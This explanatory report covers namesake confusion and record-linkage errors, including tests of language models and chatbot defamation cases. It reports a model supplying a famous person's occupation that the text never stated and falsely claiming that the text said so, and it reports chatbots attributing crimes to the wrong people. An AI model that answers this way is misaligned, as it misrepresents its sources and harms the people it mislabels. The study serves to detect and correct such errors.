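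When the text contradicted the famous person's details, no model gave the remembered answer. When the text omitted those details, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never supplied a remembered occupation, age or country, but GPT-5.6 Luna did. The table compares GPT-5.6 Luna's labels for famous names with its labels for made-up names. It also includes a separate test in which the models were given only a name and asked whether they recognised it.

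| Result | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous names recognised | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Made-up names recognised | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Near-miss names matched to the famous person | 66.0% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Occupation supplied from memory | 0 | 0 | +17.0 points |
| Age bracket supplied from memory | 0 | 0 | +14.9 points |
| Country supplied from memory | 0 | 0 | +6.8 points |

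In the recognition test, naming the famous person was the right answer to a near-miss name, because the prompt asked for any known person whose name closely resembled the unfamiliar one. In the labelling task, a small difference in spelling largely prevented GPT-5.6 Luna from supplying remembered details. It did so in only about 1% of cases with near-miss names, and never with names that shared just a first name or surname.

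GPT-5.6 Luna supplied 359 occupations, ages and countries that the silent texts did not support, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the famous person. In one case, the text said only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. The model gave her occupation as entertainment and wrongly added that the text identified her as an entertainer. A developer who checked the labels against an encyclopedia would find almost no mistakes, even though any label could be wrong for the person in the text.

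Suppose the lender uses such a model to read notes from customer calls and fill in each applicant's occupation. If 1,000 applicants have the full name of a well-known figure and their notes don't mention a job, then at a rate of 17% the model would give about 170 of them a famous person's occupation. That is under 0.2% of the lender's 100,000 files, so an audit sample drawn from all applicants would probably contain few or none of these errors. The rate may differ in real files because Wang and Song used very short texts and some of the most famous people in the world.

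A famous name can affect a model's judgements as well as its factual labels. In another test, the models rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10. When the notes on an applicant mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's average rating by 0.28 points from 1.08, and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.22 points from 4.70. The researchers chose their main predictions using 300 of the famous figures and tested them on the other 695. Gemini's increase held up in that test, but GPT-5.6 Luna's was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost every applicant a 5.

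Two simple safeguards eliminated the memory shortcuts for occupation, age and country. Name masking replaces the name with a placeholder, so the model can't recall anyone. A namesake reminder tells the model that the person may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. When the text stated these three details, neither safeguard meaningfully reduced accuracy on them.

The effects on accuracy about gender were mixed. When pronouns in the text revealed a person's gender, masking the name raised accuracy from 92.8% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 85.9% to 100% for GPT-5.6 Luna, presumably because the name no longer distracted from the pronouns. Gemini 3.8 Flash was already at 100%. The reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy to 77.7%, partly because the model more often answered "cannot determine" when the text contained the answer.

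Masking also requires a program that finds every name, and it is unsuitable when the task is to identify someone. A language model that links records cannot ignore the names in them, and a chatbot can't answer "Who is Daniel Marsh?" with the name hidden. A developer can still run a labelling task twice, with and without names, and inspect the answers that differ. Wang and Song found that this check flagged 12.5% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers. Using the masked answer wherever the two disagreed raised the model's accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, but required twice as many requests.

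The overshadowing results differ from the finding that current models always followed a contradictory text. On one public test of such conflicts, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the correct answer only 8.5% of the time with ordinary decoding, according to Zhang and colleagues. Current models are much more capable than Llama-2-7B-chat, which may explain most of the difference. The tasks also differ, because a model can copy "plumber" from a text in front of it without knowing anything about the plumber, but it has to recall the right man from training to answer a question about the Bristol teacher. Wang and Song did not test that kind of recall for two real people with the same name.

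### Why the false statement sounds certain

A model can be well calibrated over all the questions it receives and still be confidently wrong about one person. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about Daniel Marsh, and 95 of them mean the arsonist while the other 5 mean the teacher. A model that always describes the arsonist, with 95% confidence that it has the right man, is perfectly calibrated but wrong every time someone asks about the teacher. A test on typical questions would find few errors because most people who ask mean the arsonist.

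The chatbot's wording can hide even the remaining 5%. The model's uncertainty lies in the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, but the answer contains only the selected words. A model that split its probability 60–40 between the two men could still state plainly that Daniel Marsh went to prison, and a reader would see no sign that the other 40% was on a teacher.

A familiar name also makes an unsupported answer more likely. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied remembered occupations for 17.2% of the figures whose names it had recognised and for none of the 14 it had not. Even if the rate were 17% for unrecognised names too, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing none in a group that small. However, made-up names never produced a remembered occupation either, which supports the same conclusion. The rate was also higher for people who had attracted steady attention on Wikipedia (30.7%) than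 for those with a single month of high interest (7.3%). People with steady attention probably appear in more of the training text, though Wang and Song could not check this.

A model can recognise a name without knowing which person it refers to. In the recognition test, the models were told not to guess, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 14% to 20% of the made-up names. Wang and Song treat these answers as false familiarity. Some of the answers may have been correct, because the researchers excluded a made-up name only if it belonged to someone with at least ten linked pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites. In either case, a model could recognise the name of an applicant it had never encountered and answer as if it had encountered that person.

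Scoring rules may teach models to guess. Wang and Song cite a 2025 argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that tests which penalise abstaining encourage confident guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model trained to maximise its score would always guess.

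A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses c points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). This is the same as the lender's rule for accepting a link. With a nine-point penalty, the threshold is 90%.

As predicted, the instructions that Wang and Song added to their prompts strengthened the effect of famous names on GPT-5.6 Luna. With the standard instructions, famous names increased remembered occupations by 17.0 points. The increase was 29.3 points when the prompt promised a bonus for every answer other than "cannot determine", 25.7 when it warned that the project would drop annotators with low accuracy, and 20.0 when it told the model to work fast. The result for the accuracy warning is the most useful to developers, because such a warning sounds like a way to get more careful labels, but it led the model away from "cannot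 determine", the only answer that the text supported.

These experiments changed the instructions given to finished models, so they do not show how scoring during training affects guessing. Guessing is avoidable, though, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash supplied remembered occupations, ages and countries in at most 0.1% of cases, whatever instructions they were given.

Better scoring would not solve the whole namesake problem. The model in the earlier example was 95% sure that a question about Daniel Marsh concerned the arsonist, so a penalty of nine points would not stop it from answering. It would abstain only if the penalty were above 19 points, or if the test set had enough questions about less famous namesakes to lower its estimate. A chatbot can often ask which person the user means, which is better than abstaining.

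### Cases involving chatbots

A chatbot that can search the web may give a false answer about someone because the model learned a false association in training, because the search found pages about the wrong person, or because the model combined pages about two people while summarising them. The best-known cases are consistent with more than one of these explanations, and no one has publicly established the cause of any of them.

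Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran. Jeffrey Battle, whose first name is spelled slightly differently, belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the September 11 attacks. Knowing Machines describes how a search for the veteran's name on Microsoft's Bing produced a short text that combined the two men's biographies. The veteran sued Microsoft in July 2023 over both Bing and its chatbot, Copilot.

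The court in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (US District Court for the District of Maryland, 2024) never examined how the error arose. The judge sent the dispute to arbitration and put the case on hold after finding that Battle had agreed to arbitration through the terms of his Microsoft account. The error could plausibly have arisen in retrieval or summarising, because a search that tolerates spelling mistakes could return pages about both men. The model could also have learned to associate the veteran's name with terrorism during training.

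In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that an AI Overview, the summary that Google often places above its search results, falsely described him as a sex offender. It said that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child over the internet, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia had confronted him with the summary and cancelled one of his concerts. It later apologised publicly.

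CKOM reported in May 2026 that MacIsaac said the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. If so, the system most likely found those articles and summarised them as if they were about him. Google said in December that it improves the system using cases where its summaries misinterpret online content, but this general statement didn't explain the error. MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million in February 2026 and ended the case on 29 July. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reported that the notice gave no details and that no court had tested the claims. The withdrawal doesn't show whether the two sides settled or whether MacIsaac's explanation was right.

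Even a court ruling may leave the technical cause unknown. *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a review of early cases by the law firm Benesch, describes a suit by the US radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader would not take the answer as fact, given the company's warnings about possible mistakes, and that OpenAI had not been negligent. The court did not have to establish why ChatGPT had named Walters to reach either finding. His case does not appear to involve a namesake, but a court could apply the same reasoning to one that does.

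A language model can also attribute one person's crimes to another when the two don't share a name. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent years reporting on criminal trials. When he typed his name and location into Copilot in 2024, it described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). The descriptions were of defendants in cases he had covered, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. heise online also warns that judges, lawyers and others whose names appear near those of criminals could face the same problem.

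The journalist's name was on the articles, so a system that linked a person to a crime because both appeared on a page would make this mistake. Nieman Lab's article attributes the error to the statistical connection between his byline and the crimes, but does not establish whether Copilot learned that connection in training or drew it from pages it had just retrieved. Microsoft added an automatic reply to questions about the case, saying he is not guilty of any of the accusations. Copilot had also given out his address and phone number. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* that the journalist's first attempt at legal action failed.

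Nieman Lab suggests that a permanent fix would require removing the journalist's name from his articles. That could work quickly if the error came from pages Copilot retrieved, but not if the model learned the association in training. Either way, he would lose credit for his work.

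## Finding the individual records and labels that are wrong

An audit sample can show the lender that about 40% of its links are false, but it identifies only the false links in the sample. The lender can search for the rest in three ways. It can look for contradictions among the records attached to one supposed person. It can compare those records using a signal the linker did not have, such as a photograph. Or it can train a model and look for labels to which the model assigns a low probability. Contradiction checks take little work and are a sensible first step wherever people have several records. A separate signal usually gives the strongest evidence, but many files don't contain one. The third method needs only the labels and a model, but it works best when errors are random, and the lender's errors are not random.

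### Contradictions within one supposed person

The simplest contradictions are impossible dates. *Accuracy and completeness of patient pathways* describes how hospital data from across Australia were linked and how the finished groups of records were searched for people recorded as dying more than once, people with hospital records after their death, and groups of more than 5,000 records.

A program can miss a contradiction if it compares a new record only with the most similar existing record. The method in *Temporal graph-based clustering for historical record linkage* (2018) instead checks the dates in each new record against every record already in the group. In the earlier example, an incomplete record for "J. Khan, 1980" linked James Khan's records to Jamil Khan's. It conflicts with neither man's records, so the error shows up only when a program compares James's full birth date with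 Jamil's.

In English hospital data, *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* found false matches mainly where the NHS number and the hospital patient number disagreed, or where the records might belong to twins. Twins share a birth date and usually an address, so those two numbers were the only identifiers in the file that could separate them. But NHS numbers are sometimes wrong, so a disagreement did not always rule out a link. The researchers accepted pairs with different NHS numbers if nothing suggested a multiple birth and the match weight was above 35. The threshold for other pairs was 22.8.

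The lender can locate false links by looking for register entries linked to more than one applicant. If each entry describes a different person and nobody applied twice, at least one of the links to such an entry must be false. The lender has already used this rule to count false links. In the earlier example, 100 applicants shared a full name and birth year with someone on the register, and the linker made 90 links to ten entries. At most ten of those links can be correct, so at least 80 must be false, and the true number is 81. The lender can't use this check to identify the nine correct links, but it knows which 90 files to review. The check misses a false link to an entry that has no other link.

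### Groups held together by one weak link

Many linkage programs treat records as points and links as lines between them. Splink's *Graph metrics* defines a bridge as a link whose removal would split a group in two, and density as the number of links in a group divided by the number possible.

Suppose James and Jamil each have ten records, and each record links directly to the same man's other nine, making 45 links per man. One false link between the two men joins their records into a group of 20 with 91 of 190 possible links, a density of 48%. Without that link, the records form two groups, each with a density of 100%.

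Splink warns that such measures are rarely definitive. A density of 40% could be above average for some files, and low density can also mean that the linker missed correct links. A correct link can also be a bridge. For example, a single record with both surnames may be all that connects a woman's records from before and after her marriage. Deleting every bridge would split the identities of some people who change their names, so the lender should treat a bridge as a reason to read the records.

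Some programs use the pattern of links in a group of records to split it automatically. *Linkage of HIV treatment and population-based surveillance records in rural South Africa* describes one that breaks up groups too large to be a single patient. It gives a link with match probability p a length of −log p and limits the distance between the two least similar records in a group. Adding these lengths along a chain is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Five links of 90% each give 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a minimum of 70% would break the chain even though each link exceeds it.

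*Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods of grouping records, including the usual one of joining all records connected by links above a threshold. One of the best, Leiden, starts with each record in its own group. It moves records between neighbouring groups whenever this improves a score that rewards many links within groups and few between them. It then treats each group as a single record and repeats the process.

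On 6.9 million South African HIV laboratory records, Leiden clustering closed 58% of the gap between the usual method's recall and the best recall that blocking allowed. Precision rose by 0.8 percentage points, only 17.5% of the corresponding gap. Leiden therefore did more to reunite split identities than to separate merged ones. Lauren and colleagues also added a final step that rejoins groups connected by a very strong link. This restores correct links that have little support from other records, but it could also rejoin the records of two people who share a name and birth date.

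All these checks need enough records to form a pattern. Stone (2024), in *Identifying "problematic" clusters in record linkage using graph measures*, proposes training a classifier to choose which groups a person should review, and considers only groups of three or more records. Two records have only one link between them, and its position can't be used to judge whether it is correct. Many of the lender's links are of this kind, joining one application to one register entry.

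### Face datasets

In a face dataset, the images themselves are evidence of which ones show the same person. For *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (2018), Wang, Chen and colleagues inspected samples from MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace, the two largest public collections of the time. The builders of MS-Celeb-1M had searched the web for the names of 100,000 celebrities and kept about 10 million images. MegaFace contained 4.7 million Flickr images that software had grouped by appearance into about 670,000 supposed people. The researchers concluded that in face datasets with more than a million images, over 30% of the images typically had wrong labels.

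A picture in a dataset can carry the wrong person's name in two ways. A swapped label gives a picture of one person named in the dataset the name of another. An outsider is someone who isn't one of the people named in the dataset but whose picture carries one of their names. In one study, adding swapped labels to a cleaner dataset reduced accuracy more than adding outsiders did. A likely reason is that a swapped label teaches a model to confuse two people it is also being trained to tell apart.

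Cleaning the training data improved accuracy almost as much as adding millions of images. A model trained on a sample of 3.7 million MS-Celeb-1M images picked the right person out of a million images 66.2% of the time. After reviewers cleaned the sample, cutting it to 1.76 million images, accuracy rose to 70.7%. Training on all 8.6 million images that the researchers had gave 71.7%.

The review method affected how many errors reviewers caught. In a test with 30 celebrities, volunteers were most accurate when they found the right face in a picture and drew a box around it. They were least accurate when they answered yes or no to one face at a time, perhaps because the task was so easy that their attention drifted. But they could answer over 1,000 yes-or-no questions an hour and draw only 180 to 300 boxes, so the researchers used the yes-or-no method to clean the large samples. Bansal, Castillo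 and colleagues (2017), in *The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification*, checked their reviewers' attention by planting five pictures of a different person in every screen of 50, and counted only the votes of reviewers who reliably spotted the planted pictures. The lender could similarly plant known false links among the files it sends for review.

To find merged identities, a developer can look for names whose pictures differ too much. Face recognition models turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for pictures of the same person. Varkarakis and Corcoran (*Dataset Cleaning*, 2020) applied this to CelebA, which has 202,599 images under 10,177 names. For each name, they measured the distance between the two least similar images, then inspected the 310 names with the largest distances. All but nine contained pictures of the wrong person. This shows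 that the ranking found errors at the top of the list, but not how many remained among the other 97% of names.

Varkarakis and Corcoran first trained their face model further on CelebA, which made it more accurate on those images. They warn that a model trained this way can learn to accept a mislabelled picture as showing the person named in its label. A model trained on other data would avoid this but might recognise the faces in CelebA less well.

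### The 2026 audit of MS1MV3

MS1MV3 is a refined version of MS-Celeb-1M, with 5,179,510 images in 93,431 folders, each supposedly for a different person. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) used a five-step method to search the dataset for split identities, people whose pictures were spread over two or more folders.

1. Average the embeddings in each folder, discard the 20% of images furthest from the average, and average the rest again. The result is the folder's centroid.
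2. For each folder, find the five others with the most similar centroids. Keep a pair if the similarity is at least 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical.
3. Choose up to 20 images from each folder in the pair, skipping near-copies so that one photograph saved twice does not count as two pieces of evidence.
4. Match each chosen image to the most similar one in the other folder, and count it as support if the similarity is at least 0.60. At least 15% of the images in each folder, and never fewer than two, must give support. They must also match at least two different images in the other folder.
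5. Combine three or more folders only if every pair among them passes.

The fourth step checks matches in both directions so that a stray picture doesn't cause a false merge. Suppose one picture of Ben is in Adam's folder by mistake. All 20 of Ben's images may match that picture, but only one of Adam's 20 images matches anything in Ben's folder, and the rule requires three. A check that counted only Ben's matching images would have merged the two folders. The fifth step prevents the kind of chain that joined James Khan to Jamil Khan.

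The audit found 1,887 split identities spread across 3,850 folders, or about 4% of the total. Dias and colleagues then trained the same face recognition model on several versions of the dataset, twice for each version. The last column gives how many training steps the model needed to match the best accuracy of the model trained on the original data.

| Version | Folders | Images | Average accuracy | Steps needed |
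|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93,431 | 5,179,510 | 97.20% | 208,000 |
| Split identities merged | 91,468 | 5,179,510 | 97.23% | 162,500 |
| Only the largest folder of each split identity kept | 91,468 | 5,126,117 | 97.23% | 184,000 |
| Near-duplicate images removed | 93,431 | 4,379,554 | 97.27% | 158,500 |

Merging the folders cut the training needed by about 22% but made no clear difference to accuracy, since the gain of 0.03 points is within the variation between runs. On two other sets of test images, the model trained on merged folders scored slightly better than the original on some measures and slightly worse on others. Removing near-duplicates saved about as much training, so faster training doesn't by itself show that identity errors are gone. The accuracy figures are averages over everyone in the tests, so they can't show whether the model improved for the people whose folders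 had been split.

The audit was not designed to find merged identities. Pictures of the wrong person would often be among the 20% of images that the first step discards, and the later steps do not check those images. To find both kinds of error, a developer would need to search within folders, as Varkarakis and Corcoran did, as well as between them.

### Medical images filed under the wrong patient

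A medical scan is normally stored with a header, a block of text that includes the patient's name and birth date. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* explains that radiologists generally use the header to confirm who the patient is, so a wrong header can go unnoticed until it affects somebody's care. The paper cites one hospital where 0.075% of X-rays were misfiled.

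Anatomy can provide the separate signal. *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021) showed that a neural network could reliably tell whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient. The network may have relied partly on image markings or on noise patterns specific to a patient's scans, which would be less dependable than anatomy.

Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, matched eyes by the pattern of blood vessels at the back of the eye. They trained a network on 227,004 photographs from the Rotterdam Study, a long-running Dutch health study, then audited photographs of eyes that were not in the training data. For each eye, their program linked the photographs that the network rated as similar, treated the largest linked group as genuine, and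 flagged any photograph outside it. An eye researcher then compared each flagged photograph with those in the group without seeing the network's score, so the score could not influence the verdict.

The strictest threshold flagged 414 Rotterdam photographs. Of these, 215 showed the wrong eye, 178 showed no visible anatomy, 20 were undecidable and one was correctly labelled. At looser thresholds, reviewers found another 109 errors among 424 photographs and then 39 among 425, and they stopped once most flags were false alarms. Overall, about 0.6% of the Rotterdam photographs had the wrong label, compared with 0.16% in a US study of eye disease. UK Biobank, a large British health study, had 23 errors among 8,880 photographs, all of which had the correct patient but swapped the left and right eyes. Some errors in the other two archives may also be swapped eyes, because the labels identified an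 eye as well as a person. All these rates are minimums, since the reviewers saw only flagged photographs.

The researchers also tested the network on planted errors, swapping in another patient's photograph of the same side and part of the eye, taken with the same kind of camera. When they allowed five false alarms per 1,000 correctly filed photographs, the network missed 0.4 of every 1,000 planted errors in the Rotterdam data, 1.1 in the US data and 9.3 in UK Biobank. A reviewer is still necessary because real errors are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them. In an archive of 100,000 photographs with 200 errors, the network would find nearly all the errors but also raise about 500 false alarms.

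Once a reviewer has confirmed an error, the same network can help identify whose photograph it is. In each archive, it ranked the correct eye first among thousands of candidates in at least 97% of searches. Few other methods can identify the person a misfiled record belongs to. For example, a contradiction in the dates may show that a record does not belong to James, but it seldom shows whose it is.

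Hospitals can also collect separate evidence of the patient's identity when they take the image. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* describes a camera that photographs the patient at the same moment as a portable X-ray, which can help radiologists notice that they have the wrong person. This evidence has to be unaffected by the mix-up. The photograph in A's immigration case was not, but one taken when the deportee entered prison would have been a real test.

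### Disagreement between a model and its labels

For the many files that contain no photograph or other separate signal, a developer can train a model on the labels and look for those to which it assigns a low probability. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) turned this idea into a widely applicable procedure.

The method starts with out-of-sample probabilities, which are predictions for examples that the model did not train on. For instance, the developer divides the data into four parts, trains on three and predicts the fourth, then repeats this until every example has a prediction. If the model predicted examples it had trained on, it might repeat wrong labels it had memorised.

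The next step sets a threshold for each class. For class j it is the average probability of j among the examples labelled j:

t_j = (sum of the predicted probabilities of j over examples labelled j) / (number of examples labelled j).

The procedure then estimates each example's true class by comparing its probability for each class with that class's threshold. It chooses the most probable class whose threshold is met, and leaves the example out if none is. Suppose a picture labelled "fox" gets a 90% probability of being a dog and 10% of being a fox, and the thresholds are 80% for dogs and 60% for foxes. The procedure counts it as a dog.

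The confident joint is a table of given labels against guessed classes. Examples whose label and guessed class differ are suspected errors. The developer removes them and trains a new model on the rest, giving extra weight to classes that lost many examples.

Separate thresholds for each class matter when one class is rare. A lender's model may never assign anyone a fraud risk above 50%, so a procedure that took the most probable class as the correct label would treat every "fraud" label as a mistake.

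Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to find errors in well-known datasets. They estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles were labeled as the broader category "projectile". *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a more cautious use, in which the procedure only selected possible errors and people then reviewed them.

In a face dataset, the procedure could miss a picture of someone who isn't one of the named people. If the picture doesn't strongly resemble any of them, it may not reach the threshold for any class, and the confident joint leaves it out. Swapped labels are easier to find, because the right name is one of the available classes.

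### How confident learning fails on the lender's labels

Northcutt and colleagues proved that confident learning can exactly identify label errors under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The lender's data doesn't meet this condition, because the false match rate is 6.06% for innocent applicants with common surnames and 0.32% for other innocent applicants, even though both groups have the same true class.

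Suppose the model's only input is whether an applicant belongs to the common-surname group. It predicts a fraud risk of 345/5,000, or 6.9%, for the group and 1,155/95,000, or 1.2%, for everyone else. The thresholds are

fraud: (345 × 0.069 + 1,155 × 0.0122) / 1,500 ≈ 0.025

not fraud: (4,655 × 0.931 + 93,845 × 0.9878) / 98,500 ≈ 0.985.

Everyone in the common-surname group is above the fraud threshold and below the honest threshold, so the procedure counts all 5,000 as fraudsters. It counts the other 95,000 applicants as honest.

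| | Common surnames | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed class | Fraud | Not fraud |
| "Fraud" labels | 345 kept, of which 300 are false | 1,155 flagged, of which 855 are true |
| "Not fraud" labels | 4,655 flagged, of which 4,650 are true | 93,845 kept, of which 95 are false |

The procedure keeps the false fraud labels and discards most of the correct ones, so the share of fraud labels that are false rises from 40% to 87%. If the lender removed everything flagged, the common-surname group would have only "fraud" labels and everyone else only "not fraud" labels. A new model trained on those labels would predict a fraud risk of 100% for the first group and 0% for the second, although the true rate in both is 1%.

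A real model would have more inputs, such as income and payment history, and would do better than this. It might identify some of the falsely labelled people as honest customers. But if it has also learned that a common surname raises the risk of fraud, it will assign false fraud labels in that group a higher probability than the same labels elsewhere.

The model's loss on a label measures this surprise. In the example, the loss for a "fraud" label is 2.7 in the common-surname group and 4.4 outside it. A reviewer who started with the highest-loss labels would read all 1,155 fraud labels from outside the group, most of them correct, before reaching any of the 345 inside it.

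Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, show how well the loss can identify wrong labels in easier conditions. In their main setting, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Among the quarter of examples that loss-based scores ranked highest, 77% to 87% were mislabelled. They limit their claims to cases where wrong labels mostly have larger losses than correct ones, and they propose testing for this by checking whether a random wrong label has a higher loss than a random correct label at least 75% of the time.

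The lender's data would pass that test, but the result would be misleading. Across all 100,000 labels, a false label has a higher loss than a true one 92% of the time, counting ties as half. This is because "fraud" labels tend to have high loss, being rare, and most of the errors are "fraud" labels. Among the 1,500 "fraud" labels alone, a false label has the higher loss only 27.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. A lender testing such a method should calculate the figure separately for each type of label, using links it has checked by other means.

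Methods based on disagreement flag labels that do not fit the pattern in the data. When errors are systematic, they are part of that pattern, and these methods can flag the correct labels instead. The audit sample can reveal this failure. In the sample, 13% of the links in the common-surname group were correct, compared with 74% elsewhere, so a cleaning program that flags no fraud labels in that group and every one outside it must be wrong. The lender would do better to check all 345 of the group's links by hand.

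### Tracing a language model's answer to its training data

A developer who wants to know why a chatbot called a chemistry teacher an arsonist has no label to inspect, but can search the training text for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduced the first system to do this in real time over a model's full training data, which can contain trillions of tokens. The system works with OLMo, a family of language models with open training data, and shows documents that contain exact matches to parts of an answer.

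*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes SimpleTrace, a newer tool that works in a similar way. For each token in the answer, it finds the longest run of text that starts there and also occurs in the training data. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest results, which are the longest and most unusual. This step discards stock phrases such as "was born in the city of", which would match thousands of irrelevant pages. For an answer of 200 tokens, SimpleTrace keeps ten runs and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

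Suppose a model writes a biography of Daniel Marsh, the teacher in the earlier example. Tracing might match "teaches chemistry at a school in Bristol" to a staff page and "served four years for arson" to a news report from Leeds. If no document contains both claims, the developer has good reason to suspect that the model combined two men. If one does, the error may already have been in the training text.

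An exact match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer. The model might have learned the same claim from many other pages. To test the cause directly, a developer would have to remove the suspected documents, retrain the model and repeat the question, which is rarely practical for a large model.

Tracing also depends on the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The renaming broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower at ranking the true source near the top than a method that compares overall fingerprints of the text. Tracing claims about people is likely to have the same problem, because a model that has learned about a conviction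 can describe it in words that no article used.

The most important part of an answer may have no match in the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the matched tokens were in its intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision, which was probably the shortest part. A false statement about a person, such as "He is a convicted arsonist", can be just as short, which leaves little text to search for.

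For most commercial chatbots, only the developer can trace an answer to the training data, because the data are private. Even a successful trace may not find an incorrect record, since the staff page and the news report about the two men called Daniel Marsh are both true. The developer can still search the training text for the name and count how many people it refers to. If there are two, the developer should first test questions about the less famous one.

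## Bounding the effect on the model's outputs

Some false labels will stay in the training data however carefully the lender searches, but the lender can still bound the error in the model's predictions. A bound is a range that must contain the true value if the stated assumptions hold. For example, if an audit shows that at most 2% of applicants with common surnames are on the fraud register, the model's prediction of 6.9% for that group is too high, even if nobody can identify all the false labels responsible.

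### Solving the label equation

The label equation, q = r·p + f·(1 − p), gives the share of a group labelled "fraud" (q) from the true rate (p), the recall (r) and the false-match rate (f). Solving it for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the common-surname group, q is 6.9%, r is 90% and f is 6.06%, so p is 0.84 / 83.94, or 1%. The lender can therefore recover the group's true rate without knowing which labels are wrong. But q and f are so close that a small error in f changes p substantially. If the lender believed that f was 5.5%, it would calculate p as 1.7%, and if it believed that f was 6.5%, it would get 0.5%. An f of 7% would give a negative rate, so the lender would know that one of the figures was wrong.

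The audit put the precision of the group's links between about 8% and 21%, so between about 27 and 72 of the group's 345 fraud labels are true. That counts only the people the linker found. If the linker finds 90% of those on the register, dividing by 0.9 gives a total of 30 to 80 people, or 0.6% to 1.6% of the group's 5,000 members. The model's 6.9% is more than four times the top of that range.

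Recall is often the less certain figure. If the linker finds only 70% of the group's fraudsters, the range becomes 0.8% to 2.1%. Even with 72 true labels, recall would have to fall to 21% for the true rate to reach 6.9%.

For everyone else, the same calculation gives a true rate of 0.9% to 1.1%. If recall is 90% in both groups, applicants with common surnames are from about half as likely to nearly twice as likely as others to be on the register, whereas the model learned that they were 5.7 times as likely. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 5%, this estimate is precise enough to show that refusing the whole group is wrong, because every value in the range for applicants with common surnames is well below 5%.

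These results depend on the accuracy of the audit. If the reviewers had wrongly rejected ten links, the best estimate for the group would rise from 1.0% to 1.8%. The equation can't be used for the 100 applicants who share a full name and birth year with someone on the register. Their recall and false-match rate are equal, so it would divide by zero. The range is for the group's average risk, and some members may have a much higher risk.

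Finally, the range describes who is on the register. This can differ from who committed fraud, because the register may include people whose identities were stolen and omit people whose fraud was not detected.

### Which errors change the answer

The lender's equation works because a link itself creates the label. Linkage errors have different effects in other projects. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, suggest asking whether a link implies a fact about the person, whether people need a link to be included in the data, and whether errors can split or merge people. If people without links are left out, the bound has to allow for how they might differ from the people included. If errors can merge people, two patients admitted to hospital once each may look like one patient who was readmitted.

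A linkage error matters only if it changes the information attached to a person. Suppose the linker joins one registered fraudster to another fraudster's entry. The link is false, but the label "fraud" is correct, so an audit that counts only false links would overstate the number of wrong labels.

Doidge and Harron also describe a way to estimate the total number of false links from the number of impossible ones. Suppose 12 of the lender's links join someone who applied in person to a fraudster who was in prison that day. If 2% of all wrong pairings would produce such a conflict, the 12 links imply about 600 false links in total. The estimate assumes that the linker's false links are as likely as other wrong pairings to produce a conflict.

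Simple best and worst cases are often enough. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* describes a study of children with Down's syndrome in which researchers chose plausible ranges for the numbers of missed and false matches, and for the share of false matches that joined comparable records, then tested whether their results held across those ranges. Doidge and Harron add that false links are often rare enough to ignore, because many linkers aim for very high precision. The lender's precision is only 60%, so it can't ignore its false links.

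### When nobody knows where the errors are

Suppose the lender has not audited each group and knows only that 700 of its 100,000 labels are wrong. The common-surname group has 5,000 members, 345 of whom are labeled as fraud. The number actually on the register could be anywhere from 0, if all 345 fraud labels are false and no matches were missed in the group, to 1,045, if all 700 errors are missed matches in the group.

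| What the lender knows | Possible true rate in the common-surname group |
|---|---|
| 700 labels are wrong | 0% to 20.9% |
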